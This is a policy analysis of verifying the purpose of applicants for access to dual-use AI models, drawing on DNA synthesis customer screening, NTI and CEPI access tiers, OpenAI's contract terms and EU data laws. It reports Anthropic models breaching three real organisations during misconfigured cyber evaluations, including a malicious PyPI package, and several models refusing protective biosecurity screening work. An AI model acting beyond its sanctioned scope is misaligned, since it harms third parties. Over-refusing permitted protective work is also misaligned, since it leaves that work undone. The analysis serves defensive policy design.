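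The June order complicated these talks. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that on 10 September the Commission confirmed ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. ENISA did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, and a person familiar with the matter said the UK institute had not received it either. It is unclear whether Anthropic or the US government decided to withhold it. Anthropic has since released Mythos 5.2. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by September.

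Under the AI Act, the EU's AI Office can also require access to general-purpose models to evaluate them. But this power is for regulation, so an agency that wants to use a model to find flaws in its own computers has to negotiate access.

Australia's government was in contact with Anthropic in April, but its agencies reportedly received briefings but not access. In early June, Anthropic extended Glasswing to Australian organisations, giving them access to Mythos Preview, the earlier model. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, welcomed the inclusion of both government and private companies, according to Information Age's *Anthropic gives Mythos AI to Australia's cyber defenders*. Anthropic said the June order affected only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so the Australian organisations may have kept their access throughout. It is unclear whether they have since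 received Mythos 5.

The United States Studies Centre, a research institute at the University of Sydney, argues that Australia should press for priority access as a US ally instead of building a frontier model, because training one could cost more than a billion US dollars by 2027. It reports that Britain is lobbying for a list of approved countries. Such a list would shorten the wait for British and Australian defenders, but access would still depend on country, so a criminal in London might qualify while a hospital in Jakarta would not. The centre also suggests reserving the more powerful models for national security agencies and vetted organisations that will use them defensively. This would admit fewer people and require officials to examine what each organisation does.

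The US government takes part in reviews for Anthropic's highest cyber tier, so it can influence whether an electricity company in Australia, a US ally, may use that tier to test its own grid.

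## How far a stated purpose can be verified

If an AI provider can't learn an applicant's purpose from a passport or an employer, it can ask the applicant. The answer is about the future, so the provider can't check it as it would a date of birth. It can only look for facts that are more likely if the applicant is telling the truth, such as a contract for the work or a laboratory to do it in.

Companies that make DNA to order have much more experience than AI companies in checking why a customer wants a product. Their problem is similar, because someone developing a vaccine and someone trying to make a weapon may order the same gene.

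### Customer screening by DNA synthesis companies

A laboratory can send a synthesis company a genetic sequence as text and receive the DNA by post. In 2002 scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, which showed that the technology could also be used for harm. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces voluntary screening by gene synthesis companies to the mid-2000s. The US government issued screening guidance in 2010 and revised it in 2023. The 2010 guidance was the first from any national government, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*.

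DNA synthesis companies screen both the order and the customer. Software compares the ordered sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and flags any "sequence of concern", meaning one that could help somebody build a dangerous agent. According to *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis*, the company verifies identity and basic legitimacy when the customer opens an account, and checks the delivery and payment details when the customer orders. It asks who will use the DNA, and for what, only if the software has flagged the order.

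Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian (2026), in *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis*, compare four sets of rules, from the US and UK governments, an international standards body and the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an industry group. All four treat the legitimacy of the customer and the legitimacy of the use as separate questions. Two of the three authors work at IBBIS, a nonprofit in Geneva that has written forms and guidance to help companies apply such rules. Together, the rules and the guidance make checks rise with risk roughly as follows:

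| Order | What the company checks |
|---|---|
| A harmless sequence, such as the gene for a fluorescent protein | The name against government watchlists, whether the email address works and matches the employer, and whether the delivery address looks right on a map |
| A sequence of concern | Also identity, by video call, outside identity service or government ID; research record or project documents; a written description of the use; and a biosafety officer's signature or other evidence |
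| A large part of a regulated pathogen's genome | All of this with closer scrutiny, and any government licence the customer needs |

Most customers of DNA synthesis companies never order a sequence of concern, so they never have to explain themselves. But the companies don't share a scale of risk. One screening tool sorts flagged sequences into five levels, while others only distinguish higher from lower concern. A customer ordering the same gene might therefore face more questions at one company than at another.

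### What each kind of evidence shows

A signed declaration is the easiest evidence of purpose to provide and the easiest to fake. In the comparison by Carter and colleagues, a written description of the intended use is the only specific evidence of purpose that all four sets of rules explicitly require, but customers often write nothing more than "research purposes". A fuller description helps only if the reader can judge it. At an IBBIS workshop, a participant with a PhD in biomedical engineering had to assess sequences from a citrus disease, the malaria parasite and a dangerous strain of *E. coli*, among others. He said he had "new appreciation for the other side", meaning the people who do the screening.

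A signature shows who made a claim and gives the provider clear grounds to withdraw access if the claim proves false. This discourages people with a reputation or a contract to lose from lying, but someone planning a crime will sign a false statement anyway. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that the attackers behind the GTG-1002 espionage campaign had falsely claimed a defensive purpose.

Project and funding documents are harder to invent because other people help produce them. A funder has usually read a proposal before paying for it, and the provider can look up the award on the funder's website instead of trusting the applicant's copy. Under IBBIS's guidance, a company checks that the documents are recent, agree with the rest of the form and fit the sequences ordered. This can expose an applicant who has a grant for work on soil bacteria but orders sequences from a human virus.

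Such documents show that a project exists, but not that the request belongs to it. A virologist with a real grant for influenza vaccines could use her access for work her funder never reviewed. Reviewers could also easily turn away a legitimate start-up that has no publications and good reasons to keep its business plan secret. Carter and colleagues add that this evidence is laborious to collect and hard for reviewers to connect to the particular sequence a customer wants.

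In cybersecurity, a provider can ask for proof that an applicant controls the system to be tested. If she says a website is hers, the provider can give her a random code, ask her to publish it at a certain address on the site and check that it appears. The maintainer of an open-source program could publish a code in the program's official repository. This method requires no documents and works for people who have no employer or use a pseudonym.

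But people can control a system they don't own. An attacker who has already broken into a server can publish the code as easily as its owner can, and an employee who edits the company's website may have no authority to attack it. Proof of control is also little help with software that many people run. Anyone can install Firefox on their own laptop and prove that they control the laptop, but an exploit that works there may also work on millions of other computers.

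When the system belongs to somebody else, the best evidence is the owner's written permission. A contract for a penetration test normally names the systems, dates and methods the tester may use, so it gives the provider much of what it needs to judge whether the test is legitimate. But an applicant can forge the contract, get it signed by someone without the authority to do so, set up a shell company to "hire" him, or use a genuine contract for one system to get help attacking another. The provider can catch some of these tricks by calling the owner on a number it found itself, but this takes time and requires testers to tell an AI company who their clients are.

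In biology, no owner can give permission on behalf of everyone a virus might infect. The nearest substitute for that permission is a government licence. DNA companies may not know the licensing rules in every country they sell to, and they usually have no duty to ensure that foreign customers have local approval. Export licences are easier to rely on, because the government grants them directly to the company, so the customer has no chance to alter them.

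Under IBBIS's scheme, a provider need not assess the planned use if a biosafety officer or similar professional has reviewed and approved the work. This person knows the laboratory and can ask questions an outsider wouldn't think of. However, the applicant supplies the contact details and could list a friend posing as the officer. Providers also find real officers hard to reach while impatient customers wait. Even a detailed approval doesn't list everyone who might join the project or every sequence they might need.

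IBBIS at first wanted institutional approval from every established life sciences institution, but dropped the idea after hearing of highly reputable laboratories that had no formal approval process, including some funded by the Institut Pasteur. For laboratories without such a process, it now recommends that companies verify at least two other facts, for example that the institution is an established legal entity and that it provides biosafety training. These facts are easier to check, but they concern the institution and don't establish what the order is for.

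### Tests of the companies' checks

In the best-known test, two MIT graduate students tried to buy DNA fragments that could be used to rebuild the 1918 influenza virus, which killed about 50 million people. The FBI oversaw the experiment, according to DC Journal, and the students used simple tricks to disguise the orders. Genetic Literacy Project's *The Spanish flu killed 50 million people* (2024) adds that they ordered on behalf of an organisation that does no laboratory work and requested delivery to an office with no laboratory space. Of 38 companies, 36 shipped multiple fragments, including 12 of the 13 that belonged to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Only one company detected a hazard and asked for proof of biosafety approval. Both accounts are opinion articles, but they agree on the main figures.

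The result is alarming, but it doesn't measure how well companies judge purpose. Most of them apparently never asked about it, because they do so only after flagging a sequence, and the students had disguised theirs. The one company that recognised the danger asked a question that an organisation without a laboratory would have struggled to answer. An AI provider that asks for a purpose only when a classifier flags a request has the same weakness, because it won't check the purpose of any request the classifier misses.

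Later tests may have covered the customer checks better, but their results are secret. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC) planned one for 2024 and 2025. EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes a design that would vary both the customers' attributes and the risk of the sequences they order. This can separate the two kinds of failure, since a company that ships a dangerous sequence to a university but not to an unknown buyer is at least looking at the customer.

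IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), by staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, concludes that screening across the industry is inadequate against determined buyers. It draws on one study the staff carried out with EBRC and two others from 2023 and 2024. The researchers withheld the studies partly to avoid revealing specific weaknesses, which is sensible but prevents outsiders from checking the conclusion. The staff also say they ordered a short fragment of the Ebola virus genome, which arrived at their shared office without any questions from the seller.

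These failures went unpunished partly because screening has depended on companies' own word. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* notes that there was no agreed way to verify whether a company screens effectively. Gammack, who works at a DNA company, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that the current system is "largely an honor system" and that companies that skip the checks may win the order.

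On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stricter DNA screening policy, described in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Suppliers to federally funded life scientists will have to verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will test suppliers and their screening software with simulated attacks instead of accepting their assurances. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It doesn't cover privately funded buyers, so a customer who wants to avoid questions can still pay with private money and look for a careless seller.

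Cost is another reason for weak checks. Acelas, Palya and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*, cite estimates that for each flagged order, checking the sequence costs £0.53 and checking the customer costs £73. They tested whether AI models could do some of the customer checks more cheaply. The models and two human experts investigated 41 customers, each paired with a simulated order for a sequence of concern. For each customer, they had to confirm the employer, type of institution and email domain, search sanctions lists, and find earlier work related to the order.

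The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with access to specialised databases, was correct on 90.2% of the checks and the experts on 89.0%, a difference too small to be meaningful. Checking each customer cost $1.18 with the model and $14.04 without it, including a person's time to decide on the order. Several other models, including GPT-5, were dropped because they frequently refused the task on biosecurity grounds, an over-refusal that blocked protective work.

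The lead author judged which answers were correct while knowing which came from models and which from people. More importantly, all 41 customers were real researchers. Seven had no record of work on sequences of concern, which tested whether screeners would notice a mismatch, but none was an impostor with a false history. Acelas and colleagues therefore measured how well screeners find public records, but did not test how often they would catch a customer who lied.

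### An example with 100,000 applicants

Nobody knows how often purpose checks stop people who intend harm. IFP says no one is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a bioweapon, so DNA companies have no cases from which to estimate a rate.

Suppose that 100,000 people apply for access to a powerful model, of whom 100 intend harm. The provider first checks identity, and 99% of the honest applicants and 50% of the harmful ones pass. The other harmful applicants fail because, for example, their documents are forged or the provider has banned them before. The provider then checks the stated purpose of everyone who is left, and 90% of the remaining honest applicants and 20% of the remaining harmful ones pass.

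| | Honest | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Apply | 99,900 | 100 |
| Pass the identity check | 98,901 | 50 |
| Pass the purpose check | about 89,011 | 10 |

Together the checks stop 90 of the 100 harmful applicants. The identity check stops 50 and rejects 999 honest people, or about 20 for each harmful applicant stopped. The purpose check stops another 40 and rejects about 9,890 honest people, or roughly 247 for each. In this example the purpose check catches a larger share of the harmful applicants it screens, but it rejects far more honest people because one honest applicant in ten cannot produce convincing evidence.

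The provider can reject far fewer honest people and spend less on reviews by checking purpose only where the risk is high, as DNA companies do. Suppose that 5% of the honest applicants who passed the identity check want the dangerous capability, along with all 50 of the harmful ones. The purpose check then covers 4,945 honest people and rejects about 495 of them, and still only ten harmful users get the capability. If each review cost £73, as for a flagged DNA order, the total would fall from about £7.2 million to £365,000. These savings depend on the provider knowing which capabilities are dangerous.

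The example so far assumes that all harmful applicants are equally likely to pass each check. But a state intelligence service can supply a genuine passport, a registered company, a website several years old and a signed contract from another company it owns. Suppose ten of the 100 harmful applicants can do this and always pass both checks, while the other 90 pass at the original rates. Then 45 of the 90 pass the identity check and nine of those also pass the purpose check, so 19 harmful applicants get access instead of ten.

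Which attackers the checks stop matters more than how many. If each well-resourced attacker would do a hundred times as much harm as each of the others, the two checks stop 81% of the attackers but only about 7% of the harm. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, note that states may gain relatively little from AI because they are already capable, though even a modest improvement could matter more in their hands. They also warn that insiders can bypass verification, authorisation and monitoring. An insider at a real vaccine laboratory does not need false documents because the genuine ones support the request.

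The 20% pass rate is also optimistic because dishonest applicants who get through an identity check are likely to be the better liars, and the same skill will help them with the purpose check. In the worst case, all 50 pass it, and the provider has turned away 9,890 honest people without stopping any dishonest ones.

### Conduct after access

An attacker can state any purpose on an application form, but he eventually has to use the model for his real one, so monitoring can reveal a purpose that the form did not. If a tester has declared a contract for one bank's payment system and her requests contain a hospital's network addresses, the provider can see that they don't match. She may have made a mistake or started a second contract, but the provider can now ask her specifically about the hospital.

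Comparing a user's requests with their declared purpose is useless if the declaration is as vague as "security research", which almost any request fits. Very few requests fit a precise declaration, such as "testing the login page of this company's website in March", so precision makes a declaration more useful even when nobody can verify it at the start.

Feldman and colleagues propose that institutions vouch for researchers and that providers add up signals over time instead of relying on a single output. Several sequences that each look only slightly odd for a user's declared project would together trigger a review, during which the provider could freeze suspicious outputs. Monitoring also helps detect stolen accounts, since a thief's requests are unlikely to resemble the owner's usual work.

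An attacker can defeat a check that compares use with the stated purpose in several ways. He can state a purpose that covers the harmful work, so that no mismatch appears. He can divide the work between several providers, so that each sees only a harmless part. DNA companies have the same problem with orders split between them, and IFP reports early efforts to build a clearing house where companies could spot these orders together. The attacker can also get an exploit from the model during an apparently genuine test and use it elsewhere, where the provider sees nothing.

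Honest users also stray from their plans, because research often leads somewhere unexpected. Suppose 89,011 honest users and ten harmful ones have access, and in a year monitoring flags 1% of the honest users and 80% of the harmful ones. Reviewers would look at about 890 honest accounts to find eight attackers. This ratio is better than at the purpose check, and a review does less damage than a rejection, but some of the attackers may already have what they wanted.

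Each review also requires the user to give up some confidentiality. A reviewer has to know about both the request and the project to decide whether they fit. In security work, this may mean reading a client's source code or details of an unfixed flaw, which the tester may have promised the client not to show anyone. In biology, it may mean reading an unpublished design that a competitor would like to patent. An attacker who broke into the provider's logs would find unfixed flaws from many organisations in one place.

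Providers can reduce the intrusion on users' privacy by letting software do the first comparison and showing a person only the flagged requests. Deleting records sooner also helps, but it makes gradual misuse harder to detect. The new US rules for DNA suppliers require records for at least eight years, while OpenAI's default for abuse-monitoring logs is 30 days. The difference is partly justified because an order record reveals a sequence and a buyer, whereas an AI log can reveal months of a person's thinking. But a provider that keeps only 30 days of requests cannot compare a user's work in June with the project she declared in January.

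If the user's own employer did the monitoring, the material would stay confidential, but the employer would have to be able to do it. *Why federal agencies need to rethink trusted access*, a FedScoop opinion article by an executive at a security company, cites a US government bulletin in which 44% of organisations surveyed had little or no view of what their AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) were doing. An organisation in that position could not confirm with much confidence that its agents were being used for its stated purpose.

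### Harm from a legitimate purpose

Even perfect knowledge of a user's purpose would not guarantee a safe result. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the evaluations were misconfigured, dated back to April and involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Mythos 5 produced a malicious software package that ended up on PyPI, a public library of Python code, and ran on 15 systems.

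Evaluating what a model can do to computer systems is a legitimate purpose, and it helps developers decide which safeguards the model needs. This purpose would probably have passed any of the checks described above. The organisations were harmed anyway, because the tests were set up badly and the models acted outside them.

Biologists distinguish "biosecurity", which Chan and colleagues use mainly for preventing deliberate or unauthorised harm, from "biosafety", which they use for preventing accidents in legitimate research. Checking a user's purpose is almost entirely a biosecurity measure. In the invented example, if one in 1,000 of the 89,011 honest users caused an accident each year, there would be about 89 accidents, compared with ten attackers. Most accidents would probably do less damage than an attack, because the person responsible would try to stop them, but a model that works quickly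 and unsupervised may leave little time for that.

Limiting what a model can reach protects against both careless and dishonest evaluators. FedScoop recommends restricting users, devices and applications to the connections a task requires, so that the damage from one mistake or stolen password can't spread through a whole network. If a model under evaluation can connect only to a practice target, it can't break into a real company.

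## Granting access for a specified use

A provider can limit one piece of work by confining the model to a practice target. It could limit the whole approval in the same way, by granting access for a particular task rather than to a type of applicant. The applicant's name, employer and country would then matter only if they were relevant to the task, for example because a system's owner had allowed certain people to test it.

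### The parts of a grant

A use-based grant needs seven parts:

| Part | What the grant states | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | The work the user may do, such as finding flaws but not writing exploits | Someone with access for code review goes on to write attack tools |
| Target or data | The software, network or dataset the work concerns | A tester with one client's permission attacks another company |
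| People | The individuals who may use the access | A firm passes the access to a contractor nobody has checked |
| Capability | Which of the model's usual refusals the provider will lift | A user with a task in cybersecurity also gets help with viruses |
| Duration | The date or event that ends the access | An account keeps its reduced safeguards years after the project |
| Records | What the provider and the user keep, and for how long | Nobody can tell later whether the user stayed within the limits |
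| Grounds for withdrawal | The conduct that ends access early, and how the user can respond | The provider cuts people off for reasons they could not foresee |

Access can last until a task is finished instead of for a fixed period. A provider might let a researcher use a model to look for flaws in one component of an operating system until the system's maker has released fixes, so that access ends when it is no longer needed. But a user who wants to keep using the model then has a reason to leave the task unfinished, so the grant also needs an end date.

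Limits on capability are the hardest part of a grant to enforce, because a model that can find flaws in one program can also find them in others. A database can hide some columns from a user, but a general-purpose model's abilities are harder to separate. The provider can use a classifier to refuse requests outside the grant, although a skilled user may find wording that gets past it. It can train a smaller model for one kind of work, which removes more of the other abilities but costs too much to repeat for every applicant. It can put the model in a closed workspace that holds only the approved code and has no internet connection. Or it can run the task itself and share only the results.

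Chan and colleagues point out that specialised biology models cannot recognise a user's intent or refuse a request, so most of the protection has to come from outside the model. If a general-purpose model can refuse requests, limits on capability can also apply within an approved group, as in the tiers Marshall and colleagues propose.

### NTI's framework for biological tools

The framework that Carter and Butchello wrote for NTI in January 2026 covers AI tools trained on biological data. It sets the conditions of access according to how useful the tool could be for causing harm and how much of the tool the user gets. The user may get the full model, with its code, training data and weights, or only a hosted version.

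| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may have the full model | Who may use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A general model of proteins or genomes that nobody has validated in a laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a gene-therapy virus that evade existing immunity | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
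| 4, high | Trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens, and validated with new laboratory data on how variants behave | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that requires the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

A tool's developer sets its level by first considering how useful it could be for particular kinds of misuse, such as designing a more harmful toxin. The level may rise if the tool uses new experimental data, produces designs unlike anything in nature, or works across many organisms. Carter and Butchello would prefer a full assessment with biosecurity experts, but many developers cannot get one.

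Each step up adds checks to those of the step before:

1. Any user can have access without a check.
2. For an identifiable, legitimate user, the developer checks an email address or phone number, and a link to an institution or group with a legitimate interest in such tools.
3. For a user with a reason, the developer also makes a call or looks at a government ID, and checks that the person belongs to the scientific community, for example through publications or conferences. The user completes training on preventing misuse, if a course exists.
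4. For a user with a specific project, the developer also checks the project plans against evidence such as a grant, the institution's support or the word of a colleague who knows the work.

The third step is called "a reason to access the tool", but it mostly checks the user's identity and whether she is a scientist. A virologist with ten papers could pass it without describing her planned use. Only the fourth step examines a particular use, and it applies to just one of the eight combinations in the table, downloading a tool at level 4.

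The developer is also least able to enforce the plan when scientists download the weights. A scientist who downloads them for an influenza project can apply them to another virus the next month without anyone seeing. There is still good reason to ask for a plan before a download, since the check at the start is the developer's only chance to catch misuse. With a hosted tool, the developer can flag unusual patterns of use and look more closely at heavy users. But it can compare a scientist's requests with her project only if it has asked what the project is, so a declared project would be at least as useful for hosted access at level 4.

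Licences continue to restrict users after they download a tool. At level 2, users may pass the tool only to other identifiable, legitimate users, and at levels 3 and 4 they may not pass it on at all. The checks are lighter than those of DNA synthesis companies, which often ask for a biosafety officer's signature on high-risk orders. Carter and Butchello justify the lighter checks on the grounds that an AI tool supplies a design, not the material to build it. They would ask for more oversight if the tool also controlled laboratory robots.

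One of their interviewees warned that some scientists may not want to identify themselves, because their research interests could make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. Granting access for a specified use makes this problem worse, since a project plan reveals more than a name does. The developer can ask for only part of the plan, such as the family of viruses and the property under study, and leave out the hypothesis and any design the scientist hopes to patent. Or an outside reviewer could read the full plan in confidence and tell the developer only what limits to set, although the scientist would then have to trust the reviewer.

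Requiring every user to have a funded project would also exclude people who check other scientists' work. Carter and Butchello therefore want developers to accept peer review and attempts to reproduce a result as legitimate reasons for access whenever possible.

### Tiers for vaccine work and pathogen data

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, plans to use a similar approach for an AI platform it has just begun to build. Carter and Olsen, in *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI’s Pandemic Preparedness Engine*, write that the platform will bring together data and tools for work ranging from tracking pathogens to designing vaccines and submitting them to regulators. CEPI will sort these resources by dual-use risk and verify users more strictly before giving them access to the riskier ones. The same tiers will protect patients' data and companies'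 proprietary designs. Carter also co-wrote the NTI framework, so the resemblance is not independent support for that framework.

CEPI wants responsible users anywhere in the world to have access, especially during an outbreak. It plans to set clear, objective criteria in advance, but participants at a March 2026 workshop in Nairobi stressed that judgements about trusted users must depend on context. These aims can conflict. For example, a minimum number of publications is objective but harder to meet in a country with little research funding. A criterion about the task, such as analysing samples from a current outbreak in a laboratory approved to handle them, could be both objective and fair to such countries.

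*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* would apply controls earlier, to the data from which biology models learn. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals and plants. The model then did poorly on tasks involving human viruses. Some of the paper's authors later trained it further on sequences from viruses that infect people, and it became better at predicting which variants of SARS-CoV-2 would escape immunity. So someone with the right data can restore an ability that a developer has tried to leave out. The paper proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs):

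| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Access control |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs of use and stated intent |
| BDL-2 | How viruses from families that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive outside a host or escape detection | Identity accreditation |
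| BDL-3 | How viruses from families likely to infect people spread, cause disease, or resist immunity and treatment | Approval of the use |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity than known natural strains | Pre-screening |

Here too, identity checks begin at a lower level of risk than approval of the use. From BDL-3 upwards, researchers would work inside a closed computing environment, where the operator could keep checking their activity against the use it had approved. This is easier than monitoring how people use a downloaded model, but secure environments with enough computing power are expensive. The paper recommends that the US Congress fund a shared platform that small laboratories could use.

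The levels would cover only newly created data. The paper treats its lists as hypotheses to test, and the levels will need revision if models can learn a virus's dangerous properties from ordinary sequences, without special laboratory data.

The paper also warns that approval can be slow. Committees at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) can take months to consider a request for human genetic data. Some scientists have complained that decisions looked arbitrary or seemed intended to block disfavoured research, and a refusal is difficult or impossible to appeal. The paper proposes guaranteeing researchers a quick decision and an appeal to a neutral arbiter. It also proposes lifting the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak, because rapid sharing can then save many lives.

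### OpenAI's approved uses

AI companies could make purpose a condition of the contract. OpenAI's enterprise terms for Trusted Access for Cyber, as of August 2026, limited customers' use of the programme to "Approved Use Cases", meaning "legitimate, defensive, and authorized security purposes". The customer's answers on the application form, including how it planned to use the programme, became part of the agreement. The customer had to tell OpenAI in writing if those answers changed materially, and failing to do so was a material breach. For example, a firm that had applied to test its own payroll software would have had to tell OpenAI if it began testing clients' networks.

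The customer could give access only to its own staff with a valid need, and was responsible for everything they did with it. If it suspected that anyone was using the programme for another purpose, it had to tell OpenAI immediately. If use that broke the terms led to claims from third parties, the customer had to cover certain costs to OpenAI, and the usual cap on its liability did not apply. This liability gave the customer a strong financial reason to supervise its staff.

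But the definition of an Approved Use Case covered any authorised defensive work and was the same for a bank and a games studio so, despite the name, OpenAI had not approved a specific case. The terms specified no target or end date. They also let OpenAI suspend access at its sole discretion, without a refund, so a customer could not know in advance everything that might lead to suspension. Of the seven parts of a grant, the terms were most specific about people, because OpenAI approved particular accounts and API keys.

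The terms for government access were narrower. They covered only lawful, authorised defensive work in support of an approved government mission, a government environment, or protected infrastructure that a government had validated. Contractors had to stay within that scope, so a defence company could use the model to protect an agency's network but not the company's own payroll system, even if the same engineer did both jobs. The limit to defensive work would also allow a county's IT department to use the model to repair its software, but not allow the county police to use it to break into a suspect's phone.

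OpenAI was therefore willing to define use more precisely when the customer was a government. Approval still started with the organisation, as it does now. On OpenAI's current form, *Request Daybreak Access*, applicants first identify their organisation and then state whether it is a government entity or works on behalf of one. In August, OpenAI also told applicants that an ID check and a review of basic company information would follow. A contract can limit an organisation's use, but only after OpenAI has accepted the organisation as a customer.

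### Two European laws that examine purpose

The European Union has gone further in its law on the European Health Data Space, which lets people reuse health records and similar data. Official bodies will issue a permit only for work that serves public health, policymaking, official statistics, teaching, scientific research or better care. The law prohibits certain uses, such as advertising, raising someone's insurance premium or developing tobacco products. This resembles the lists of allowed and prohibited purposes that Byun and colleagues proposed for databases, with a public authority deciding whether each use fits.

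An applicant must explain in detail the intended use, its expected benefit, the data needed, who will see the data and for how long. The permit records the purpose, the data, the named people and the duration, which can be up to ten years and can be extended once by up to ten more. To update the permit, the user must request an amendment. Users work in a secure environment that logs their activity, and they can take out only non-personal data. Some violations, including use for a prohibited purpose, carry a maximum fine of €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

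The law considers the applicant as well as the purpose. Applicants need suitable qualifications and expertise, and only public bodies, or those working for them, can get access for public health, policymaking or official statistics. A drug company can still apply for access to do research that leads to a product, so for research the purpose matters more than the type of organisation. The article on applications simply allows a natural or legal person to apply, but KEI (2026), a nonprofit that works on access to knowledge and medicines, explains that applicants must be established in the European Economic Area, or in a country that the EU has recognised as giving EU applicants reciprocal access or that has joined the shared data network. A hospital in Jakarta with an excellent project might therefore have to wait for Indonesia to qualify.

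The authority has three months to decide on a complete application and can take three more. It must then obtain the data, and normally has two months after they arrive to make them available. A researcher could wait eight months, plus the time the data's holder takes to deliver them. That wait may be acceptable for a study of cancer records but not for work on a software flaw that attackers could find next week. The law has a faster route for public health bodies and a simpler one for people who need only statistics, which they can receive without seeing the records. These rules are untested because they apply only from 26 March 2029, according to Mondaq's *European Health Data Space Regulation sets requirements for electronic health record systems*.

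Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers access to data held by very large online platforms and search engines. A national regulator grants "vetted researcher" status for the specific research described in an application. The research must help people understand systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections, or assess what platforms are doing about them. The researcher has to show that the data and the period of access are necessary and proportionate, disclose who funds the work, protect the data and promise to publish the results free of charge. The regulator can end access if the researcher no longer meets the conditions.

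Article 40 also requires vetted researchers to belong to a research organisation and be independent of commercial interests, so an unaffiliated engineer who wanted to study the same risk with the same method would not qualify. The conditions do not mention nationality or place of residence. The health data law, by contrast, is open to individuals and companies but limits where they can be based.

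### One grant from application to expiry

The volunteer who maintains a file-compression program under a pseudonym has no employer to vouch for her. Suppose she lives in Brazil and wants a model to find memory errors in the program, which attackers could exploit by sending people a damaged file. With a use-based grant, her request might proceed as follows:

1. She applies to test the next version of her program. She asks for help finding errors and making a small file that triggers each one, so that she can confirm her repairs. She does not ask for exploits that would take over a computer.
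2. The provider gives her a code to publish in the program's official repository, which shows that she controls it. A reviewer also checks the project's history, since somebody might have taken it over the day before.
3. The provider approves one account, protected by a physical security key, for 30 days or until she publishes the repaired version, whichever comes first. It copies the code from the repository into a closed workspace without an internet connection, so that she cannot rename another program and load it as her own.
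4. Within the workspace, the model will find errors and produce files that trigger them. Its other safeguards stay in place. The provider keeps a log for 90 days after the grant ends, and warns her that loading other code or sharing the account will suspend her access.
5. On the ninth day, the model finds an error in a library, a piece of shared code, that her program and thousands of others use. Someone else maintains the library, so her grant does not cover it.
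6. On the 26th day she publishes the repaired version. The provider closes the workspace, although four days remain.

The fifth step shows why a use is hard to define in advance, since nobody could have predicted that the search would lead to the library. Forcing the model to stay silent about the error would leave thousands of programs at risk, but letting her continue freely would allow her to use her own program as a way to test anybody's code. The grant could let the model describe the error well enough for her to report it privately to the library's maintainer, but require an amendment before the model made a file that triggered the error. Because the reviewer already knows her and the project, the amendment might take only a day and would not require a new application.

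Even after her access expires, her test files can still crash copies of her program that haven't been updated. The provider could keep the files in the workspace and let her run her tests there, as the health data law does with patients' records, but she might want them later to check that the error has not returned. Letting her keep files that only crash a program is probably worth the risk, but the provider should be stricter with a working exploit.

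Because she has not had to give her name, the provider loses the deterrent effect of a real identity. The provider could reasonably accept a pseudonym for crash files in a closed workspace and require a passport for full exploits.

OpenAI and Anthropic would require her name for their lower tiers. If she passed, they would reduce the safeguards for defensive work in general, which is more than she needs to repair one program.

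### Four applicants under four tests

The tests give different results for four people who ask a US provider for access. The first is the volunteer, and the second is an American engineer at a large US software firm who gives "security research" as the purpose. The third works at a hospital in Jakarta that wants to test its own patient portal. The fourth is an American tester at a reputable US firm who has passed every identity check but does not have the target's permission.

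| Applicant | Identity test | Organisation test | Nationality test, US applicants only | Use test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer with her own program | Passes only if she gives up her pseudonym | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Engineer at a large firm | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails until he names a task and a target |
| Hospital testing its own portal | Passes | Passes if the provider recognises the hospital | Fails | Passes |
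| Verified tester without permission | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |

The tester is the only one of the four whose request is illegitimate, and only the use test stops him. This assumes that the provider asks him for proof of the owner's permission and that he cannot forge it convincingly.

A provider deciding whether to serve the hospital can replace its preference for domestic customers with a use test, but the test cannot override the law. If the US government required a licence for every foreign user, as it briefly did in June 2026, the provider would have to obtain a licence or refuse the hospital. Officials could apply a use test themselves by licensing work such as a hospital's tests of its own systems, instead of approving named countries.

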